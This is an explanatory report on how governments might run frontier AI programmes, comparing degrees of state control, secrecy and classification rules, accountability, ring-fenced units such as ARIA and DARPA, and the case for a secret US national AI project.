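# Government-run frontier AI programmes: organisation, secrecy and accountability

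## What a government-run AI programme is, and how secret programmes are managed

A government-run frontier AI programme is a state's effort to build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The state sets the goals, pays for the work and directs it, regardless of who employs the staff. No state has publicly acknowledged running a programme that has reached the frontier. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading models, and governments buy them, test them or regulate their makers.

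In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Other people want a smaller, protected unit inside the state, or a public laboratory that publishes what it learns. Still others want governments to stay out of AI development altogether. Much of the disagreement concerns cost, speed and safety. But a state that builds powerful AI in secret also hides it from the legislators, auditors, judges and journalists who would normally check what the state does. How much that matters depends on exactly what the state controls and hides.

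### Five degrees of state control

Governments can control AI development to very different extents. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a single project under direct US government control as the extreme end of the range. Regulation is at the mild end, where companies build models for their own purposes and the state attaches conditions. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, a company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) had to tell the government, describe how it would limit the hazards, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the company did not have to run any particular test or report any particular capability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

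The state has somewhat more say when it buys AI by contract. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer of that size can specify what it wants and switch suppliers, but the supplier still owns the model and decides what to train next.

In a directed consortium, the state sets a common goal and divides the work among several companies, which keep their own staff and shareholders. The nearest current example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy effort to apply AI to science. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion of computing to it, according to a Townhall opinion piece, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). A president might push a consortium much further by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive control the distribution of essential materials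 and facilities and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a government might use these powers to monopolise the computing needed to train frontier models, so that nobody outside its project could train one. This would look a lot like nationalisation, though the companies would keep their owners. Lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

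A government can also own a laboratory and hire a contractor to run it. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, the US Department of Energy owns the site and sets the mission, while a private company, Triad National Security, employs the scientists and manages the laboratory. This arrangement avoids civil service hiring and pay rules without giving the contractor a say over the laboratory's mission.

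Finally, the state can do the work itself, through an agency with its own staff. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, runs dams and power stations this way. Congress had earlier rejected Henry Ford's bid to take over the government's factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that advocates of more public control over computing, electricity and data now cite the authority as a precedent.

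An AI programme is government-run if the government decides which model to train and for what purpose. Who owns the facilities is a poor guide to this. The contractor-run laboratory and the agency clearly qualify. A consortium qualifies if officials fund and direct its work, but not if they only set a goal and wait. Regulating AI or buying it does not make a programme government-run.

Once a government moves from regulating AI models to training them, it is examining its own work instead of other people's. The examination is only as good as the separation between the officials who build the model and the officials who check it.

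Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a "Light-Touch" world of private development with a "US National Project". They rate the risk of misuse as high under light-touch rules and low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to the technology. They rate the risks of war and of "lock-in", which includes a lasting authoritarian regime, as middling under light-touch rules and high under a national project. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who favour an international halt, and nobody has measured the risks. Readers can accept the trade-off without sharing the researchers' pessimism, because when fewer people control the technology, it matters more who they are.

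### What the programme needs and what it could hide

Training a frontier model requires very large numbers of specialised chips, electricity to run them, data, and researchers who know how to do it. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI considers China a genuine competitor because it has the technical talent, the energy production and, for now, the chips. A state programme would also need security good enough to keep other states out. The most tempting target would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, concluded that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights.

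These needs make complete secrecy difficult. A chip maker has to fill the order, a utility has to supply the power, and colleagues will notice when well-known researchers leave their jobs. US data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*. A foreign intelligence service might therefore learn of a programme through its suppliers before most of the country's legislators had heard of it.

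A programme could try to hide any of seven things. The reason for secrecy is different for each, and so is the overseer who is left uninformed.

| What the programme hides | Why it might | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief who copies them has the model | Outside safety researchers cannot study the model's inner workings |
| Training methods | A rival could use them to train an equal model, and then a better one | Independent scientists cannot look for faults or deliberately planted behaviour |
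| Capabilities | A rival would know what to defend against | Legislators and emergency planners cannot tell which laws or defences the country needs |
| The model's instructions, meaning the written rules on whom it obeys and what it refuses | An attacker could search them for gaps | Inspectors and government lawyers cannot check whether the model serves the law or one official |
| Uses | Targets would take cover | Courts, and the people on the receiving end, cannot challenge a decision |
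| Budget | Spending gives away scale and suppliers | Auditors and spending committees cannot judge value or find waste |
| Existence | Rivals would speed up and opponents would organise | Journalists and voters do not know there is anything to ask about |

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others. It is strong for model weights, because hiding them protects the whole investment and hinders oversight fairly little. Few overseers need a copy, since a tester can put thousands of questions to a model on the programme's own machines and take away only the answers. Barnett and Scher treat the security of weights as a separate problem from the security of "algorithmic secrets", the know-how behind training. This makes sense because someone who stole the weights would have the current model, whereas the know-how would help them build the next one.

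The model's instructions may be only a few pages long, and reading them would not help a rival build the model. But an inspector could learn from them whether the model has orders to report lawbreaking by its own superiors or to conceal it. Secrecy about a programme's existence is the most sweeping kind, since nobody can request a document, question a budget or bring a case about a programme they have never heard of.

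Hiding a programme from overseers also does not guarantee that rivals cannot get access to it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has, though he gives no proof. If a government programme's model were stolen in the same way, a foreign power would have it before most of the country's own legislators had been briefed.

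### Classification, clearance and compartments

Governments already have systems for managing secrets, and a secret AI programme would presumably use them. The US system is typical enough to serve as a guide. Classification is the formal decision that releasing information would harm national security. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials choose one of three levels based on the harm they expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

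A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. It does not entitle that person to see all such information. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for their official work, a condition known as need-to-know. A general with a Top Secret clearance who is merely curious about a submarine programme does not meet this condition.

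The need-to-know rule lets whoever holds a document decide who else needs to see it. With compartmentation, managers make that decision in advance. They divide secret work so that each person learns only the part their task requires, whatever their clearance, and they keep a list of who may know each part. To join the list, a person must be "read in" by an official, who formally admits them to the compartment, explains what it protects, and has them sign an agreement to keep it secret.

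Suppose a government trains a model to find weaknesses in a foreign air-defence network. Managers might split the project into four compartments. The data team gathers technical manuals and computer code but does not know which country is the target. The training team knows the method and handles the weights but has never seen the target network. The evaluation team measures how well the finished model breaks into practice networks that resemble the real one. The operations team knows where and when commanders will use the model, but not how it was built. A few people in the programme office know all four parts. An engineer on the training team may hold the same Top Secret clearance as an officer in operations and still have no right to ask about the officer's work.

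If a spy recruits the engineer, the foreign power learns the method and perhaps gets the weights, but does not learn the plan of attack. Compartments restrict auditors in the same way. An auditor with access only to the training compartment could check what the chips cost but would not learn who the model is for.

A special access programme (SAP) is the US government's most formal way of restricting access to classified information. The 2009 order defines it as a programme for a specific class of classified information, with safeguards and access rules stricter than those normally required at the same classification level. Only a few senior officials may create one, among them the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for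 deciding who gets access would not protect it sufficiently. They must also keep the number of such programmes to an absolute minimum.

The Department of Defense sorts its special access programmes (SAPs) by how much it discloses about them. It confirms that an acknowledged programme exists but keeps the details secret. For an unacknowledged programme, it also conceals the programme's existence. For a small group of "waived" programmes, it further restricts the reports that Congress would otherwise receive under statute. SAP status is a set of access rules and does not by itself exempt a programme from the law. How much an outsider can find out depends on the type of SAP and on who is given access.

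The computers would probably come under special rules too. US law treats a federal information system as a "national security system" if it involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, military command, or equipment that is integral to a weapon (House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager*, 2026). An interagency committee dating from 1990 handles the security of these systems. A model for intelligence or military work would easily qualify, and the civilian bodies that oversee the security of other federal computers would then have a much smaller role in overseeing it.

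### Why accountability runs on information

People use "accountability" loosely for many good qualities in a government, so a narrower definition is useful. The political scientist Mark Bovens proposed one in 2007 that many scholars have adopted. Under his definition, an official is accountable to a person or body when the official must explain and justify their conduct, the person or body can question and judge it, and the official may face consequences. All three conditions are required, so publicity or good advice alone does not count as accountability.

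Leaders can fulfil their duty to explain what happened only if they know about it, and in an AI programme they may well not. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and the technical staff who work directly with the model will see them first. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have those staff report at regular intervals, each time the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. The reports would go to the project's leadership, its internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team, all of them inside the project or the executive branch. Such a system might well prevent a disaster, and leaders need it to give a truthful account to anyone, but it does not make them answer to an outsider.

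To judge a programme and not just hear its explanations, an overseer needs facts that the programme did not select, and enough expertise to see what is missing from them. This is hard for a cleared overseer, an outside scrutineer who may see secret material but may not publish it. A senator might read in a secret briefing that a model passed its safety tests and suspect that the tests were too easy, but be unable to ask the university scientists who could quickly settle the question.

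People with the power to impose consequences on a programme can use it only if they have the relevant information. A committee can cut a programme's funding only if it can find the programme in the budget. Judges cannot act until someone brings a case, and that person must first learn that the programme has affected them. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. Telling one trusted outsider everything may therefore achieve little if that outsider can neither act alone nor tell the people who can act.

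### The position in December 2026

No state is publicly known to run a frontier AI laboratory. Public institutes train language models, including Switzerland's Apertus and Abu Dhabi's Falcon, but these have not matched the leading companies' systems. A fully secret programme would not appear in public records. However, the government running it would have to hide its chips and electricity use as well as its paperwork, so a large secret programme is unlikely, though possible.

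US policy leans against the government developing AI itself. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration gave the federal government the job of creating conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". The administration also has a "compute roadmap" for national security agencies, which Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes as a plan to give them enough computing power to run advanced AI. Agencies that run a model trained by a company are acting as customers. On regulation, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September, and various bills and drafts in Congress, none of which has consensus support.

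The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) explains that Trump has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force will not function as a research laboratory. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

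The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at this first official meeting, members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force is also building a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The charter reportedly leaves open whether companies should be legally required to send such warnings (*Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hindustan Times).

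On 3 December members of the Force met six of the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This gives the state less control than even regulation would, because a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise but not a law. The Hindustan Times reports a related complaint from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that the Force itself has no durable strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

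## The case for a small protected unit inside the state

People who favour a small protected unit want a government to house its AI laboratory in a ring-fenced unit, which stands apart from its parent department and has its own leadership, budget and rules. They expect a laboratory run by an existing department to fail, because the ordinary rules on hiring, buying and budgeting would slow it down while companies moved ahead.

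### A national laboratory at full scale or none

The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* made a detailed case for a small protected unit inside the state in June 2023. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, issued the report with William Hague, a former Conservative leader. It proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced AI systems and work out how to control them.

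The argument starts from the state's lack of expertise. Companies do most frontier research, and competition gives them reasons to put safety second. The institute feared that the largest companies might one day have more power than the state. Officials could not regulate these companies well because they did not understand what went on inside them. The government could ask the companies for advice, but they would have a stake in the answer. A public laboratory would give ministers experts with no such stake.

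Sentinel would develop ways to inspect and contain the most capable models, and fund types of AI that companies neglect because they are harder to sell. The institute wanted it to understand the frontier but not to advance it without improvements in safety. The proposal is a borderline case of a government-run frontier programme. A laboratory that only tested companies' models would not qualify, but Sentinel would also design its own models and work "at the cutting edge", which would be difficult without some large training runs.

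The institute listed four "red lines" and predicted that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them. The laboratory needed a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory. It needed the legal freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder that Parliament had created the year before. Its security had to keep dangerous models away from hostile states and contain the models themselves. It also needed a large budget, for which the institute's yardstick was DeepMind, the London AI company that spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with another part of Google. The institute thought the government should not fund a laboratory at all unless it would pay for one that could be "globally relevant".

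The institute put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected billion-dollar training runs soon. On those figures, Sentinel's budget of £1 billion a year might have covered only its salaries and one large run. This makes the all-or-nothing condition awkward for ministers, since a cheap version of the laboratory would not meet its advocates' own standard.

The institute wanted to free up money by winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which it said had not kept the country at the cutting edge. It also argued that money was not the only problem, because groups such as Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, had achieved a lot on relatively low budgets. That example supports the demand for better leadership but weakens the one for £1 billion. Times Higher Education reported that Sir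 Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, called the criticisms "ill-informed" and asked the government to invest in AI research that would build on the Turing's work.

### How ring-fencing works

Advocates usually want several protections at once, because each deals with a different way in which governments slow research down.

Separate legal status protects a unit from reorganisation. A team inside a department takes orders from its officials, and a new minister can merge it with another team or close it. A unit with its own legal identity can employ people, own property and sign contracts in its own name. If an Act of Parliament creates the unit, ministers must also take a public legal step to abolish it.

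Protected funding is money that the government commits for several years and cannot readily cut or move to other uses. A department short of cash can save money quickly by postponing research. A laboratory that expects this will hesitate to reserve computing for three years or offer a scientist a long contract. Sir Paul Nurse's review of British research recommended more protection for the funding of existing public laboratories, and the UK government repeats that passage in its response.

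Even a unit with a secure budget may need permission to spend it. Officials normally write a business case setting out the expected costs and benefits of a large purchase, and the Treasury may have to approve it. The Tony Blair Institute objected that a business case assumes someone knows in advance what the research will discover. Delegated spending authority lets the head of the unit commit money up to an agreed limit without seeking approval, so an AI laboratory could reserve scarce chips in the week they became available.

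Pay is a particular problem in AI because companies compete for the same few researchers. Civil service scales tie salary to grade, and the highest grades usually go to people who manage large teams or budgets. A unit outside the scales can pay a brilliant engineer well even if they manage nobody. Nurse's review also called for fewer constraints on pay in public laboratories, and attributed those constraints to the Treasury.

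Procurement rules normally require public bodies to advertise large contracts and judge competing bids by published criteria. The rules protect against favouritism and give losing bidders a way to complain, but they take time to follow and work badly when the buyer cannot yet describe what it needs. Dominic Cummings, who championed ARIA as Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wrote that he insisted on freeing it from procurement and "value for money" rules because they obstruct fast, effective work. Ball quotes him in *Is Aria, the UK’s new R&D agency, the answer to low growth?* and adds a reason to take the complaint seriously: the ordinary rules did not stop the government from abandoning a health service computer project after ten years and £10 billion.

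Fixed terms for technical managers keep a unit's knowledge current, since someone who left a leading laboratory ten years ago may know little about how it trains models today. They also give managers less reason to keep a failing project alive than a permanent job would. A cap on headcount keeps the unit from growing a bureaucracy and makes managers close a weak project before they can start a better one.

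These protections also remove some of the people who could block the unit's plans. A Treasury official who reads a business case can demand an explanation, judge it and refuse the money, which meets all three of Bovens's conditions for accountability. Advocates accept this loss because they think nobody can forecast what the official is asked to judge. Their argument is persuasive for a speculative experiment, but less so for a building or a large order of chips, where officials can compare prices and check whether the unit needs what it is buying.

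### DARPA's managers and Johnson's rules

The best-known protected unit is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers choose a difficult technical problem, fund people in universities and companies who might solve it, and stop funding those who make too little progress. William Schneider, a former Pentagon adviser, writes in the foreword to a 2020 collection from the think tank Policy Exchange that DARPA had about 100 such managers and a budget of $3.8 billion. Its professional staff typically stayed for three to five years and then returned to universities or industry.

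In *Visions of ARPA*, the editors, Mansfield and Owen, adapted this model for Britain. They proposed an agency with fewer than 50 employees and an annual budget of £250 million to £300 million. A manager who wanted to fund a project would have to convince only the head of their office and the agency's director, with no formal bidding rounds or peer review. Ministers would choose the agency's two to four broad missions and review them every five years, but they would not control individual grants. Mansfield and Owen also thought that if more than half the projects fully succeeded, the agency was being too cautious.

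DARPA shows that a unit can have a lot of freedom without separate legal status. It is part of the Department of Defense, but Congress lets it hire experts outside the normal civil service process and sign agreements that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. It also has a rich customer in the armed forces, which can buy what its projects produce. Schneider warns that attempts to copy DARPA elsewhere have mostly disappointed.

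Unlike DARPA, an AI laboratory would build things itself, so the Skunk Works, a small division of the aircraft company Lockheed, is a closer match. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who founded it in 1943 and later led the design of the U-2 spy plane there, wrote 14 rules for running it. The first gives the manager almost complete control of the programme and has them report to a very senior executive. Other rules call for timely funding, so that the team does not have to keep asking for money, and for pay that does not depend on how many people someone supervises.

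The third rule restricts staff numbers "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 per cent of those on a normal project. It applies to everyone with any connection to the project, including the customer's staff. Another rule requires the military to keep its project office small. The cap therefore limits how many people can check the work as well as how many can do it.

Johnson wanted the team to account for its spending. His rules require thorough records of important work, though few reports, and a monthly review of what the project has spent and what it will cost to finish. The team accounts to its customer, and another rule strictly controls access by outsiders. This can work well when the customer is a capable air force that wants a good aircraft at a fair price, but it gives much less protection to people the customer might harm.

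### What Parliament removed from ARIA and what it kept

ARIA funds research that other public bodies might consider too risky. The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows it to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure if the possible benefits are large. The Act also made ARIA a corporation separate from the Crown. Ministers cannot dissolve it until ten years after the Act passed, and then only if both Houses of Parliament approve. The chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

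Some of the protection is weaker than ARIA's reputation suggests. The Act lets the government give ARIA money but does not guarantee any amount, and ministers can attach conditions. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) record a government commitment of £800 million, but a later government could change it. ARIA also needs a minister's consent for what it pays its staff, though the Act does not limit how many it employs.

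The budget later grew. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), a transcript of questions to ARIA's leaders, gives a figure of £1 billion over five years. That is about £200 million a year across all the fields of science ARIA funds, a tenth of what the Tony Blair Institute had recommended for ARIA.

Parliament exempted ARIA from two important controls. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the public procurement regulations would apply to the agency. Many other controls stayed in place. ARIA still answers requests under a separate law on environmental information and publishes its replies, according to a Lords exchange in Hansard's *ARIA* (2025).

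| Control | Does it apply to ARIA? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | No | Journalists cannot use the Act to obtain ARIA's internal papers |
| Environmental Information Regulations | Yes | Anyone can ask for information about work that affects the environment |
| Public Contracts Regulations 2015 | No | The 2022 Act freed ARIA from the duties these rules place on public buyers |
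| Public audit | Yes | The Comptroller and Auditor General examines the accounts and reports on them every year |
| Annual report | Yes | A minister must put it before Parliament |
| Public records law | Yes | ARIA's records have the same legal status as those of other public bodies |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Yes | The Ombudsman can investigate how ARIA is run |
| Ministers' powers | Yes | Ministers appoint the chair, can demand information and can give binding orders on national security grounds |

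Ministers can learn much more about ARIA than the public can. The Act lets them demand information even if ARIA has promised to keep it confidential, with exceptions for data protection and legal privilege.

ARIA is audited, but its exemption from procurement rules removes an earlier check on its spending. Meg Hillier, who then chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told Ball that ARIA was a challenge "from a value-for-money perspective", though it remained accountable to Parliament for public money. She had some sympathy with the reformers and found Whitehall's normal processes very slow. The auditor can report afterwards that ARIA spent money badly, but a tender might have prevented the mistake, and a losing bidder would have had the motive and knowledge to challenge the decision.

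The exemption from freedom of information is harder to defend. Ministers argued that a small team should not spend its time answering requests. But DARPA, the model for ARIA, has worked under the equivalent American law for decades. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told the committee that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret". ARIA publishes its ideas for new programmes and asks for comments before it funds them. This is good practice, but ARIA decides what to publish, and a later chief executive could publish less.

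### The chair's job at Anthropic

In September 2026, a dispute over a conflict of interest tested these arrangements. Matt Clifford, who had chaired ARIA since its foundation and had advised the prime minister on AI, accepted a senior job at Anthropic but planned to remain ARIA's chair. MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* reports that Anthropic said he would take no part in ARIA's decisions about the company.

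Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's letter of 4 September to the AI minister. Much of the research ARIA funds concerns AI or uses it. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could be too serious to manage by having someone sit out certain decisions.

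Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessment and complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly, in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Onwurah welcomed the resignation but said that "important questions remain", according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

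Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, before the public announcement on 2 September. Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit the company, and ARIA had to report to the department fortnightly on its use of the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger conflict-of-interest procedures.

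His letter explains what the department did but does not include the assessment or directly address whether some conflicts are too serious for this kind of safeguard. The Act lets ministers remove a chair on any grounds they consider appropriate and make regulations about conflicts of interest, but they judged that Clifford could stay. He left after the arrangement became public.

The case shows a difficulty in the argument for a protected unit. Its advocates want the state to have experts without a commercial interest, but they also want leaders from industry and managers who serve for a few years and move on. Many of the best-qualified people will therefore have recently worked for an AI company or will soon want to. ARIA funds many kinds of science, so a chair with a job at an AI company could sit out some decisions and still be useful. At a laboratory devoted to frontier AI, the same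 chair would have to sit out almost every decision.

### Independence without secrecy

A unit is independent if outsiders cannot easily give it orders or block its decisions, and secret if they cannot find out what it is doing. People often confuse independence with secrecy because the Skunk Works had both. But a military project can be secret while senior officers control every detail, and a public laboratory that publishes all its results and needs Treasury approval for a new computer is open without being very independent.

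ARIA's research on cooling the climate shows how a unit can be both independent and open. The subject is controversial, so ARIA appointed a committee of outside experts to oversee the programme. Its members reviewed the funding proposals and can see all the information about the projects. They cannot stop a project, because Gur thought that a committee with a veto would reject anything unusual. But they can raise concerns publicly at any time without ARIA's permission.

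Openness also mattered in the Clifford dispute, where Onwurah could object because she knew that ARIA existed, who chaired it and where he was going to work. At a secret laboratory, officials might have agreed the same safeguards in August without anyone outside knowing to question them.

A protected AI unit would still need some secrets. The Tony Blair Institute's demand for strong security makes sense for model weights, but it does not justify hiding the unit's budget, its leaders' outside jobs or the rules its models follow. British freedom of information law already lets public bodies withhold material to protect national security or commercial interests, so a unit could keep its weights secret without a blanket exemption like ARIA's. Answering requests would take up some staff time, a real burden for a unit with a strict cap on headcount. Its parent department could reduce that burden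 by providing staff outside the cap to handle requests.

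## The case for a secret national project

A protected unit would add a public laboratory to a field that companies lead. Supporters of a national project think the state should go much further by taking charge of the country's most advanced AI work, including the work companies now do, and guarding it as closely as nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast and says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. But he also calls the project the only sane option, which amounts to recommending it.

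That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the top recommendation of its 32 to Congress, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. Commissioner Jacob Helberg gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how government and companies might work together, ThePrint reported, although the programme's name suggests a vast secret effort. Faster permits would leave companies to decide what to train, so a government could follow some of this advice without running a programme.

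*America's Superintelligence Project*, written by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI and published in April 2025, goes into far more practical detail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators, about how a national project could succeed or fail. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies, contract with them or only offer them incentives.

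### Four premises and what they support

The argument starts from the claim that advanced AI will determine who wins wars. Aschenbrenner focuses mostly on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expects soon after AGI. He thinks it will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, for example by enabling drone swarms that could destroy nuclear weapons before launch. A lead of a few months might then settle a conflict.

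Nobody can check a forecast like this in advance, and it does not by itself show that the state should train the models. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner notes cost more than the Manhattan Project, and the armed forces decided how to use it. Nuclear weapons suit his argument better, because private companies help make the components but may never possess a finished weapon, while a company that trains a model necessarily has the finished product.

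Aschenbrenner also argues that no company can keep a determined foreign state out. If China can copy the weights, American spending on AI pays for a Chinese model as well, and the American developer's safety precautions do not restrain the copy. He thinks this is almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

He objects to company executives controlling superintelligence because he thinks one of them might be able to overthrow the US government. He compares private control to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. In a democracy, elected governments control the armed forces, and courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain those governments. AI companies have tried to design their own restraints, but he says these collapsed at the first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November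 2023 and took him back within days.

Finally, someone must decide how fast to go. Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety tests are ambiguous. Waiting three months would allow more testing, but intelligence indicates that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A company might never see that intelligence, and if it waited it might lose to a domestic competitor. A single national project could use some of its lead to work on safety. He thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. But he admits he is not confident that a government would handle such decisions competently, so this premise mainly shows the weaknesses of companies.

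| Premise | Support for state control | Support for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will decide wars | Strong for control over military use, weaker for control over training | Strong for military uses, and for capabilities a rival could prepare against |
| Companies cannot keep foreign spies out | Moderate, because the state could guard private laboratories without running them | Strong for weights and training methods |
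| Executives should not command such a system | Strong | None, and it is a reason for openness |
| Only a government can balance speed against safety | Moderate, if officials are competent | Weak, and limited to the intelligence behind a decision |

The premises about war and espionage support both state control and secrecy. The other two mainly support state control. The objection to executives even counts against secrecy, because a government is safer than a company only if courts and legislators can restrain it, and secrecy makes that harder.

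None of the premises requires the government to hide the project's existence. Aschenbrenner complains that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and says the US probably should not repeat this. (A few congressional leaders did know.) Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to conceal. Spreading the computers across several states would make each site less conspicuous, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the communication links between sites would be too vulnerable. These advocates therefore propose a project that the public knows about, but whose models, methods and uses are secret.

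### The evidence of espionage

*America's Superintelligence Project* says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Some of the evidence is public. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data in the company's cloud.

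Most of the Harrises' evidence about model weights comes from unnamed sources. Laboratory employees told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together made it possible to access and copy some of the company's most sensitive secrets. He said managers and security staff had known about the flaws for months and had not fixed them.

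These accounts make theft plausible, but outsiders cannot check them, and people who agree to speak to investigators about security may be unusually worried about it. The Harrises also advise Americans to assume that China already knows every training secret US laboratories have. If so, any remaining American lead must come from something else, such as better chips, and tighter security can protect only future discoveries. The Harrises accept this and think those discoveries are still worth protecting.

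Training methods are especially hard to guard. Researchers told the Harrises that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient and take ten minutes to explain to another expert. Physical security at a data centre can't stop staff from sharing such an insight, so the Harrises want to monitor them closely.

Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities by putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. A national project could prevent this by keeping its models to itself, but not if it sold access to them. The same report recommends an American alternative to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download.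 Legislators worried about losing American technology are therefore asking for more openness in some models as well as stronger defences.

Even if Chinese espionage is as bad as the Harrises fear, the government could protect the companies instead of taking over their work. The Harrises recommend regular briefings on foreign threats and help from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, whether or not a national project goes ahead. The espionage argument for state control is strongest where a company would struggle to protect itself, such as against armed sabotage or pressure on an employee's family abroad. But Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, so state control would not guarantee security either.

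### How the project would work

Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. The Department of Defense might deal with the venture much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility approved for handling secret intelligence. They would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave.

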